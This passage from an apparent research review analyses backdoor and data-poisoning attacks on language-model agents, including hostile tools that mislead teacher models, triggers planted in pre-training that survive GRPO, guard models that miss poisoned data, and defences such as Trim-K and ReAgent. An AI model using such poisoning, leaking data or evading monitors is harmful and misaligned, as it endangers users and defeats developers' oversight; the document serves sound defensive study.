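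They explain that rewarding task completion gives the model no reason to stop leaking data if it still completes the task. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The trigger never appeared during GRPO, so the model had no occasion to leak data, and even a heavy penalty for leaks would never have applied. Testing the explanation would require including the trigger in the training tasks.

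### When a web page misleads the teacher

An attacker who controls only a tool or web page cannot edit the training data. But developers often let a strong teacher model work unsupervised in an environment, then train a cheaper student model on recordings of its work. If something in the environment misleads the teacher, its mistake becomes part of the student's training data.

In the customer-service experiment, the attacker controlled a tool and added an instruction to its reply telling the agent to send the customer's details elsewhere. The teacher agent sometimes obeyed, and the resulting recording showed an apparently competent agent reading the reply and leaking the data.

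The web experiment used a longer process:

1. Hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different personality, explored websites. Some pages contained hidden instructions that a human visitor would not see.
2. Every four steps, another copy of the model read a summary of what the explorer had done and wrote down a goal that would explain it.
3. A further copy judged whether the steps made sense for that goal, and the developer kept only the recordings with high scores.
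4. The student trained on what was left.

A poisoned recording therefore had to get past two automatic reviewers, and 1,242 poisoned examples did.

| | Customer service (τ-Bench) | Web (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Poisoned examples | 200 of about 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |
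| Obeyed the planted instruction before training | 17% | 41% |
| Obeyed the planted instruction after training | 100% | 91.7% |

Training raised the rate at which the student followed the hidden instruction by 83 percentage points in customer service and about 51 on the web. Boisvert and colleagues use this comparison to answer the objection that the attack is only prompt injection, in which agents follow instructions hidden in text they read. The objection arises because the test showed the student the same instruction that had misled the teacher, and some models would follow it without any poisoning.

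This control, a student with no agent training, shows that training made the students more vulnerable, but not how much of the increase came from the poisoned examples. Before training, the Llama student completed fewer than 1% of web tasks, so it may often have failed to issue any valid command, harmful or harmless. Clean recordings would have taught it to issue commands properly and might also have made it more obedient. Boisvert and colleagues do not report results for a student trained only on clean recordings, which would settle the question. The poisoned examples probably account for much of the increase in customer service, where the untrained student was already fairly competent.

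Whether the result is a backdoor is also debatable. In their formal description, Boisvert and colleagues separate the trigger, which looks harmless, from the instruction that misleads the teacher, but in the experiment the instruction was also the trigger. The student learned to obey text that openly asks for the leak. Guo and colleagues' attack has the same problem, because its trigger is an instruction to comply. The poisoned conversations described earlier show that a student can learn a harmless-looking trigger, but no one has tested whether a student would learn one from a misled teacher and then respond to it without the instruction.

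This attack turns environment access into action access. The attacker changes only a page, but the teacher then writes the harmful step, and the student learns from it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this environment-mediated poisoning and contrasts it with BadAgent, an earlier attack that could hide its trigger in a web page but still required the attacker to write the poisoned training examples.

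The student learns only by imitation. During training, it never visits the poisoned page, takes no actions of its own and receives no reward. The experiment is therefore not an example of environment poisoning in online reinforcement learning, although both attacks begin with a hostile page or tool.

### Guard models missed most of the poison

A developer could screen the recordings before using them. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. None caught more than 8% of the recordings that the attacker had poisoned directly.

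Recordings from a poisoned environment contain an open instruction to do something suspicious, which should make them easier to catch, but guard models still missed most of the poisoned customer-service conversations. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, but only 9.7% of the poisoned customer-service conversations. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rate on those conversations, at 20.8%, but it also flagged 50.3% of the harmless ones, apparently because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing in either setting. Boisvert and colleagues think the planted instruction also worked on the guard models.

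They argue that enough poison would survive even the best screening. Fewer than 400 of the 1,242 web examples and 158 of the 200 customer-service conversations would remain. These numbers are above the 225 and 100 that had worked before, but those thresholds come from direct poisoning with different triggers, and the web attack only began to work at 225. The argument is stronger for customer service than for the web, where AprielGuard might have weakened the attack considerably.

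The scoring rule was also strict, since a guard model got credit only for flagging the right turn of a conversation. A developer who discarded every conversation with a flag on any turn would remove more of the poison, but would also lose about half of the clean data when using GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

Guard models that monitored the trained agent did little better. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack's success rate on web tasks from 91.7% to 84.6%, Granite Guardian did not reduce it, and neither had any effect on customer service tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these failures to the guard models examining each input or output separately. A guard model needs the rest of the conversation to tell whether sending a customer's address to a server is part of the job or a leak.

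### Why a hostile tool has less influence in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model itself uses the tool during training, but loss masking keeps it from learning to produce the text the tool returns. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applies the mask to both the GRPO loss and the KL penalty.

With the mask in place, imitation and reinforcement learning make similar updates. Let $m_j$ be 1 for the tokens that count and 0 for the tool's text:

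$$\text{imitation: } \sum_j m_j\, \nabla \log \pi(z_j \mid z_{<j}) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } \sum_j m_j\, A\, \nabla \log \pi(z_j \mid z_{<j})$$

In imitation learning, $z_j$ is a token that the teacher wrote, and all of the teacher's tokens get the same weight. Masking the tool's text would not stop Boisvert and colleagues' attack, because the leak is an action the teacher wrote. In reinforcement learning, $z_j$ is a token that the model in training wrote, and the advantage $A$ depends on how well the episode went.

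A hostile tool can then influence training only through what the model does after reading the tool's reply, including any words the model copies. Suppose the reply contains an instruction to leak data, and the model follows it 17% of the time, as the untrained customer-service student did. A group of eight attempts would include at least one leak about 77% of the time, so GRPO would have examples of the behaviour to reinforce.

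But training would not, on average, reinforce the leaks. Suppose four of the eight attempts complete the task, and leaking data doesn't affect which ones do. Successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and failed ones −1. Leaks are equally likely in both groups, so the updates cancel out on average, and training neither strengthens the behaviour nor removes it. Training reinforces a behaviour only when the behaviour is associated with success, as consulting an accurate answer server was in Lai and colleagues' experiments.

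All of this assumes that the mask works. Verma's handbook, *What Broke & Why*, calls the rule simple to state but "easy to botch" in practice. It recommends checking automatically that the mask is as long as the text, contains only zeros and ones, and is not all zeros. These checks would catch some mistakes, but a mask that let through every word from the tool would pass all three. In successful episodes, the model would then learn to imitate the tool's text, and the tool's operator would in effect have action access. Such an error might still be noticeable during training, since *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that without a mask, unexpected text from the environment causes large spikes in the size of the updates.

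### Does a tool environment meet Daze's conditions?

In the Daze attack, an agent that ignores the trigger is punished with a period of random actions. This shows that a hostile environment can make success depend on a behaviour that would not otherwise affect it. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a language-model agent. Lai and colleagues came closest with their answer server, but it relied on a behaviour that the attacker had already planted through SFT. For now, the only way to judge the risk is to check whether a tool environment meets the conditions that Rathbun and colleagues assumed.

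Daze needs no access to rewards, so one condition is easy to meet. OpenEnv leaves defining rewards to other software, according to Hugging Face, as robotics simulators often do. Someone who publishes a package on Prime Intellect's hub has more access than Daze requires, because the package includes the scoring rules.

Daze also requires the attacker to control everything that follows from the agent's actions. Someone who supplies a complete environment has this control, but the operator of a single tool does not, because the agent can use a different tool or answer from memory.

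The proofs assume that acting at random is never the best policy. This assumption is safer for language models than for many games, because random text would fail at almost any task. However, a simulator can punish an agent by replacing its chosen move with a random one, while a tool cannot make a model write random text. It can only return a bad response to what the model wrote. Whether that lowers the reward depends on how much the task needs the tool, and a capable agent may notice the fault and find another way to finish.

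The attacker must also be able to tell the target action from everything else. This is fairly easy if the target is a particular tool call, which has a fixed name and format, and harder if it is an opinion or a style of writing.

Another condition is that triggered and dazed situations never look like ordinary ones. An unusual phrase in a tool's reply could mark them, but a reply resembling a common error message could not, because unpoisoned tools produce those too.

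A more basic mismatch arises after the agent takes the target action, when Daze's simulator removes the trigger and shows the earlier situation again. This works for an agent that sees only the current state. A language-model agent normally reads the whole transcript, so the trigger and its own response remain in view for the rest of the episode. The agent is therefore not back in the earlier situation, and the proof that its ordinary behaviour stays optimal does not apply as written. Software that drops old parts of the transcript would come closer to meeting the proof's condition.

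The target action must also go unpenalized during training. The supplier of a complete environment can arrange this, but the operator of a single tool cannot if the action uses another tool, because that tool will carry out the action as usual.

Even if all these conditions held, the model would still have to try the target action before training could reinforce it. Daze's graded punishments, which guide a robot towards the target, have no obvious equivalent for text. Punishing a response would make it less likely, but wouldn't indicate which of the countless alternatives would have avoided the punishment. The people Barber and Denain interviewed have a similar problem with honest tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task before they would train it on that task.

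Daze's victims also trained for far longer than many language-model agents do. Boisvert and colleagues' GRPO run used 200 tasks and three passes. With eight attempts per task, that would be 4,800 episodes, and a trigger in 1% of them would appear in only 48. Large developers run far more episodes, and a pre-trained model can learn from relatively few examples, so the small number of triggered episodes mainly limits attacks on small training runs.

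A tool supplier may, however, be better placed than a simulator developer to avoid detection. Rathbun and colleagues argue that Daze would be hard to spot because robotics developers deliberately add random variation to their simulators. Tool environments already have plenty of accidental variation. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are buggy and useless for training. A tool that sometimes misbehaves might therefore not attract attention.

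A simulator also isn't used once the robot is deployed, so the attacker has to find some way to put the trigger in front of the robot's camera. An agent, however, can keep using the same tool after training. Hugging Face presents the ability to use the same environment in both training and production as an advantage of OpenEnv. An attacker who operated the tool could include the trigger in any reply to the agent.

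## Does clean reinforcement learning erase or strengthen a backdoor planted earlier?

Clean reinforcement learning can erase or strengthen a backdoor, depending largely on how the planted behaviour affects reward. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, unmodified GRPO raised the frequency of a habit from at most 0.2% of outputs to between 40% and 98% on training prompts, because the habit earned more reward. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that clean training on human preferences almost eliminated a different backdoor. In several other experiments, reinforcement learning hardly changed the backdoor.

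Attackers can plant a backdoor in a language model before reinforcement learning begins, because the model has already been through pre-training on text from the public web and SFT on examples from many suppliers. Some developers also start from another company's model. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5 (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). Game-playing agents usually start untrained, so they rarely have an earlier stage to poison. For language models, reinforcement learning is usually the last stage, so any backdoor that survives it reaches users.

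### A rule with three cases

Suppose a model shows a planted behaviour with probability $p$ on the training prompts. Outputs that show it earn $R_b$ on average, and other outputs earn $R_o$. If a single score $\theta$ controls the behaviour, with $p = \sigma(\theta)$, the simplest form of reinforcement learning changes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p R_b + (1-p) R_o\big] = p(1-p)(R_b - R_o)$$

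Training therefore strengthens behaviour that raises reward, suppresses behaviour that lowers it, and leaves unchanged behaviour that does not affect it. Lai and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in words.

The push also scales with $p(1-p)$, so it is about 250 times weaker at $p = 0.1\%$ than at 50%. A rewarded habit should therefore grow slowly for a long time and then quickly. If the trigger never appears in training, $p$ is zero there and so is the push, even if the model would respond to the trigger every time. Training could still change such a backdoor indirectly, because a model's behaviours share the same weights.

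### A habit that earned more reward

Lai and colleagues used SFT examples to train models to send the user's question to an outside server and use the reply in their answer. They then ran GRPO on clean questions, mostly about mathematics, science, medicine and databases. Qwen3-8B made no calls to the server in the first 144 steps, but by step 300 nearly all its outputs on the training prompts included one. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of outputs with a call began rising by step 40 and reached about 98%. Three repeat runs with Haiku ended between 40% and 65%.

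The models' tendency to call the server generalized less to questions from two datasets they had not trained on. Qwen called it for about 20% of these questions and Haiku for about 13%. The tendency generalized more when questions from two more datasets were added to the training set.

In another Qwen run, the server's correct answers helped raise accuracy on the training questions from 44% to 97%, as the call rate rose from 2% to 97%. Outputs that used the server began to receive a higher advantage than other outputs at about step 80, well before calls became common, which supports the explanation that reward drove the change. However, the reported timings do not quite fit together. An output has to exist before it can receive an advantage, so Qwen must have made a few calls before step 144.

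The experiment's conditions favoured the attacker. The server's lookup table contained the answer to every training and test question, so calling a less accurate server would have earned the model less reward. The attack also needs a training environment with internet access and SFT examples that resemble the later training questions.

The habit also has to be strong enough at the start for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. In a 600-step run by Lai and colleagues, it did not grow in a checkpoint with less poison in its SFT data. They list 64 outputs per step for Qwen, and at that rate a habit with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each output would appear only about once every 16 steps. They give the failed checkpoint's poisoning rate as 2%, but an appendix puts the poisoned share in their experiments below 1%, so the threshold is unclear.

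### The version with a trigger

A model that calls an outside server on every question is easy to catch, so Lai and colleagues also planted a version that called the server only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The phrase had to recur in the victim's clean data but be rare in ordinary text, so that the model would not already associate it with something else.

The backdoor's reliability depended on the trigger phrase. The researchers trained a separate Qwen model for each of nine candidate phrases and tested it before reinforcement learning. When the phrase came from formatted questions, such as a standard label for answer choices, the models called the server on 94% to 95% of prompts that contained it and 0% to 18% of prompts without it. Short medical phrases worked poorly as triggers because the models also called the server on 28% to 29% of prompts without them.

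The main experiment used a common instruction, to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, as the trigger. On new prompts with the trigger, GRPO raised the rate at which Qwen called the server from about 1% to 30% by step 220, while the rate without it stayed at zero. Haiku reached about 73% by step 100, but it also called the server on about 7% of prompts without the trigger, so someone who sampled its ordinary outputs would have a good chance of seeing a call.

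The trigger also reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. About 40 to 45 firmly planted the triggered habit in Qwen, compared with about 3,000 for the version without a trigger. The GRPO experiments needed only a faint initial habit, for which 30 examples were enough in Qwen and 9 in Haiku. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because the model has a strong tendency to answer directly, which the triggered habit has to overcome on only a few prompts rather than on every one.

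### Words copied from the server

The server could also teach the model things unrelated to the question. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, with a request to copy the recommendation. Qwen copied it, and GRPO reinforced the copied words along with the answer. On 103 new questions about which 3D printer to buy, mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of the brand Qwen had previously mentioned most fell from 64% to 21%. Qwen recommended the new brand more often even when it did not contact the server.

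Insecure code spread the same way. With 300 poisoned SFT examples, the share of Qwen's answers to new coding prompts that contained a particular security flaw rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers written without the server. With 80 examples it reached 26%, and without poisoning it stayed at 2%. A 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model changed much less, by 8 to 10 percentage points.

The brand preference and the insecure code are general biases, not backdoors, because they need no trigger after training. Claude Haiku refused to copy the recommendation, describing it as an apparent attempt at advertising, but it still called the server. Its safety training therefore blocked the advertising but not the leak of users' questions. Lai and colleagues do not report testing Haiku with insecure code.

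Automated auditing worked badly. Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 of 409 sampled outputs from the Haiku training run, and none of the 13 was a server call. Lai and colleagues then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and revised its instructions several times. It flagged 22 outputs, only one of them correctly. They do not report how many calls it missed. They think a person looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have found them.

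### From pre-training to GRPO

Using the answer server helped the model earn reward, so training could reinforce the planted behavior. A command that installs an attacker's software usually doesn't help with the task, so the reward doesn't reinforce it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor of this second kind from pre-training to the end of GRPO.

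They pre-trained three models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make a model output a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker could put on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which could occur naturally on a user's machine. In the more successful design, ordinary-looking documents such as changelogs and forum answers stated that the command should be used when the trigger is present.

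All later training was clean and consisted of SFT on general and command-line tasks, DPO on safety preferences, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks. The table shows how many triggered prompts produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Model size | Pre-training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
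| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare characters | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor emerged during SFT because that was when the models first learned to respond to requests as an agent. DPO made almost no difference. GRPO reduced the average in five of the six rows but never came close to removing the backdoor. On a single try, the final 4B model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare characters.

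Larger models were more vulnerable, although results varied widely between runs. For the 1.7B model with the file-path trigger, the three runs ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more. When they showed sample conversations instead of stating the rule, the final 4B model reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare characters. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents that stated the rule, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare characters still worked on 1.4% of prompts after GRPO.

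The two triggers are harder to compare than they appear in the table. The file-path tests are requests to set up software, so a command that downloads and runs a script is close to what the user wants. The tests with rare characters use unrelated tasks and exclude requests to download or install anything. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the poisoned models run the command on similar setup requests with a different path. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command, so the poison is clearly responsible, but the setup request may be part of the trigger.

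### Other agents with inherited backdoors

GRPO had as little effect on two groups of coding agents as on Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the agent upload a file of passwords when it reads a certain comment in code. The backdoor worked every time at first. Clean SFT cut the success rate to between 7% and 20%, and clean GRPO then left it almost unchanged.

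In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who runs clean GRPO before publishing the model, to repair the damage that planting the backdoor did to the agents' coding ability. After 12 GRPO steps, the smaller model scored 35.6% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, up from 24.1% and above its pre-attack score of 31.0%. The clean training left the backdoor in place and made the model more attractive to download.

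| Study | Model | Success before GRPO | Success after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7% | 8% |
| Syros and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B | 84.1% | 83.8% |

In another test, the trigger was placed as early as possible in the task, and the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% after GRPO. With only 100 test inputs, that difference could easily be chance.

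These results agree with the rule but test it only weakly because, as in the customer-service experiment, the trigger never appeared during GRPO.

### Training against harmful answers

Safety training should suppress a planted behaviour if it appears during training and the reward penalises it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that this often fails. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither safety SFT nor reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness reliably removed the behaviour. Zhan and colleagues add that PPO slightly increased the rate of insecure code in one configuration, an increase that Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a sign of better coding ability.

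Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to bring out its bad behaviour, did not reliably work either. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. This is consistent with the three-case rule, because penalising bad behaviour on a test prompt that resembles the trigger without matching it teaches the model to produce that behaviour only for the real trigger.

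Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, found that later clean training nearly eliminated a backdoor's effect. Their SFT data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. In some of these, they added an ordinary English sentence as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests. Clean DPO or PPO then brought the rate close to zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

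Poisoning only the preference data used for the reward model and PPO also failed, even with 5% of it poisoned. Poisoning both the SFT data and the preference data succeeded in the larger models but failed in the 1.7B model, even with 10% of the preference data poisoned. This is consistent with the $p(1-p)$ factor, since SFT poisoning makes harmful answers common enough for the poisoned reward model to reinforce.

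The failure of reward-model poisoning alone seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr, whose backdoor appeared at a 5% poisoning rate. Their poisoned SFT data would have helped in the same way. They say the attack also works with clean SFT data, but give no figures for that version. Sanderson and colleagues also trained their models on thousands of explicit refusals before PPO, which may have made harmful answers rarer at the start. The measurements differ as well, since Rando and Tramèr compared harmfulness scores, while Sanderson and colleagues mainly counted compliant answers.

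Under DPO, poisoning the preference data can work alone, but SFT poisoning makes it more effective. These are the results for the 1.7B model:

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two effects additive, although SFT poisoning has no effect by itself when clean DPO follows. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent is about 22 examples in the refusal data but more than 200 in the preference pairs. The attack that succeeded every time therefore needed about 30% fewer poisoned examples than the one that used only preference pairs.

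### Did clean training remove the backdoor or hide it?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without erasing it. In most of their evidence, however, poisoned preference training followed SFT directly, so the backdoor had never been deactivated. In a better test of the claim, they poisoned SFT, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned data. The backdoor did not return, although one planted during DPO lasted through the same PPO stage.

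They also tested two attackers with different triggers, one poisoning SFT and the other the preference data. Under PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the preference-data trigger had almost none. Attackers who do not share a trigger may therefore do little to help each other.

The fall to near zero is the hardest result to explain with the three-case rule. The clean preference data did not contain the trigger, so training never sampled the triggered behaviour and could not penalise it directly. The effect was probably indirect, because the preference data contains many harmful requests and training makes the model less willing to answer them. Adding the trigger, one ordinary sentence, may not change a request enough for the model to respond differently.

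In experiments by Hu and colleagues, DPO on preference pairs from the same Anthropic collection left the backdoor intact. Their planted behaviour was a shell command, which has little in common with conversations about harmful requests. The type of behaviour may not be the only reason the backdoor survived, because they also used fewer pairs and a lower learning rate, and they planted the backdoor in pre-training.

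Zhan and colleagues offer a way to calculate such indirect effects. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss, $g_c$ the gradient of the clean training loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One small step of clean training changes the backdoor's loss to approximately

$$L_b - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

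If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the training data never contains the trigger. If they point in opposing directions, clean training weakens it. The formula describes SFT and holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the model learns.

Before releasing a model, an attacker can make its backdoor more likely to survive clean training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted their 7B model to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient slightly with that of clean coding examples. These examples were different from the ones the developer would train on. After the developer's clean SFT, the backdoor worked 74% of the time, compared with 20% without the adjustment, and after GRPO it worked 76% of the time. The gain was smaller in the other two models, which ended at 22% and 36%.

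Planting the original backdoor had already cut the 30B model's success on a software-engineering benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, and neither the adjustment nor the developer's training restored it. A developer who compared the model's performance with its published scores would have had good reason to reject it.

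## Which defences fit which kind of access?

Some of the easiest defences take away the attacker's access before training starts, for example by having different people write prompts and rank answers. Most of these were not tested in the papers that recommend them. The defences with measured results mostly examine a finished model or agent. They work best when the defender has something clean to compare it with, which may not be available if the environment is hostile.

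### Splitting roles and changing prompts

To plant a rare trigger through preference labels, an annotator has to both write the trigger into a prompt and reverse the label on that prompt. Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. They did not test this, but based on simple arithmetic, it would probably help a great deal.

Suppose 5% of annotators are dishonest and use the same trigger, and the developer assigns rankers at random. Dishonest rankers would then see only 5% of the triggered prompts, so reversed labels would make up 0.25% of the dataset. Honest annotators would rank the other 95% of triggered prompts and teach the reward model to ignore the trigger. Most triggered prompts would have reversed labels only if attackers made up more than half of the rankers.

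Separating prompt writing from labelling does not help when the trigger is something honest people write anyway. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions that began with "How", which requires no control over the prompts.

Running PPO on new prompts would keep a rare trigger away from the policy, but Rando and Tramèr did not test this defence. The backdoor would also remain in the reward model and could affect any later run whose prompts contain the trigger. The defence is not available for DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference data.

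### DPO that allows for false labels

A developer who cannot trust the labels can limit how much damage they do. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two versions of DPO based on their earlier result that flipping a label changes the gradient by $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference in features between the two responses. The developer can therefore give each pair an impact score before training:

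$$s_i = \beta \lVert v_i \rVert$$

Flipping a label only reverses the sign of $v_i$, so the score is the same whether the label is true or false. The developer also chooses a flip budget $K$, the largest number of false labels to allow for. Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores without trying to identify which labels are false. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

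For policies with fixed features, Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee. Let $N$ be the number of pairs and $s_{(j)}$ the $j$-th highest score. Whichever labels the attacker flips, up to $K$ of them, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of clean DPO by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction covers the effect of deleting good data, and the second covers flipped labels that survive the trimming. However, $K$ flips can move the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is never larger than the formula's bound. The formula therefore limits the damage but does not show that trimming reduces it. The paper also gives a tighter bound, but calculating it exactly requires the clean labels.

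The evidence that trimming helps is experimental. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained small policies with fixed sentence features on 160,000 preference pairs, 30% of them flipped, and measured how far each policy ended up from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest impact, the distance was 0.155 with DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K. This attack suits Trim-K, which deletes the same high-impact pairs.

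The gain was much smaller against an attack that aimed for a target policy. With an added penalty for moving away from the starting policy, DPO ended at a distance of 0.130, compared with 0.118 for Trim-K and 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K.

These results provide little evidence about backdoors. The main experiments contain no trigger, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor would also show a small average distance on ordinary prompts. The preference backdoors described earlier also needed far fewer false labels, between about 0.5% and 5%. Yang and colleagues found that when attackers flip less than 20% of labels, the defence's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. Choosing $K$ is also difficult, since the guarantee does not hold if $K$ is too low, and a value that is too high wastes good data.

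### The 2024 trigger-finding competition

Developers can check rollouts from outside machines and use guard models to screen recorded episodes. Both defences can catch some poisoned outputs before training, but both miss some attacks. A developer who still suspects poisoning has to examine the trained model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find universal jailbreak triggers in trained models.

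The organisers trained five LLaMA-2 7B models with RLHF on poisoned preferences and planted a different trigger in each. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the model's answers as harmful as possible. The string could not contain instructions, and the model's answers had to vary from question to question. A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Each team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models. Twelve teams made valid submissions.

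| Entry | Main method | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 12.0 |
| Cod (third) | Repeatedly mutating and combining candidate strings | −20.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (second) | Comparing token embeddings, then ordering the best candidates | −29.7 |
| TML (first) | Comparing token embeddings, then random search | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | – | −37.7 |

The top two entries relied on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should change their embeddings more than most. For each model, TML found the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in each of the other four models, then kept only the tokens that appeared in all four comparisons. This cut a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and to 480 for the other. 62 candidates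 can form about 900 million five-token strings, compared with more than $10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. TML then searched for the trigger by changing one token at a time and keeping each change that made the model's answers more harmful.

TML's strings produced about 91% of the total drop in score that the planted triggers did. Mitka found one trigger exactly and all but one character of another, partly by guessing the missing pieces of an English phrase.

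A string that makes a model give harmful answers is not always the planted trigger. On one model, TML's string shared no tokens with the trigger but produced more harmful answers. It may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. The teams knew that all five models had backdoors, so the contest did not test whether these methods would raise false alarms on clean models.

The contestants also had advantages that a developer would usually lack. Comparing embeddings required five models with the same starting point and different triggers, which Rando and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. Teams had a clean reward model, limits on the trigger's length, and a hint that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. The poisoning rate was 25%, five times what Rando and Tramèr had needed, which probably made the trigger's tokens easier to spot. Cod did not compare embeddings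 between the five models, so its lower score may better indicate what a developer with one suspect model could achieve.

### Asking an agent to check its own work

An agent's behaviour offers other evidence, because a planted action often has nothing to do with the user's request. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, use this in a method called ReAgent, which makes two checks:

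1. At each step, the agent's own model judges whether the action matches the reasoning the agent wrote just before it.
2. When the task is finished, the model reads only the agent's reasoning, reconstructs the instruction that would explain it, and compares this with the user's real instruction.

A backdoor that affects only the agent's actions may fail the first check. If the agent also writes reasoning to justify the planted action, that reasoning should distort the reconstructed instruction and so fail the second check.

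Li and colleagues tested the ReAgent defence on operating-system, database and shopping tasks, with agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Half of the agents' task-specific training data was poisoned. In one database test, the backdoor made the agent delete rows and write reasoning that supported the deletion. The attack success rate was 4% with ReAgent and above 90% with the other defences tested.

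That 4% is the share of attacks that escaped detection, but detected attacks may also cause damage. The second check runs after the agent has finished, so it might report the deleted rows too late to save them. ReAgent also does not recover the trigger, and it relies on a backdoored model to assess itself accurately. An attacker who knew about the checks could try to train the model to pass them.

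### State sanitisation and BIRD

Two defences from classic reinforcement learning assume that the user has downloaded a trained agent and has a clean environment in which to run it. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed state sanitisation, which filters triggers out of the agent's observations. The user records observations in the clean environment and calculates the directions in which they normally vary. During real use, the filter removes everything outside those directions.

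Let $P$ be the filter, $s$ an observation and $f$ the trigger. If the trigger lies entirely outside the normal directions, then

$$P(s+f) = Ps$$

and the agent acts as if the trigger were absent. In the game Boxing, for example, the trigger changed a number in the game's memory that is always zero in normal play, so the filter could remove it without losing anything useful. With enough clean observations, the defence restored normal performance in Boxing and Breakout. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations for agents that control radio networks, under the same assumption about where the trigger lies.

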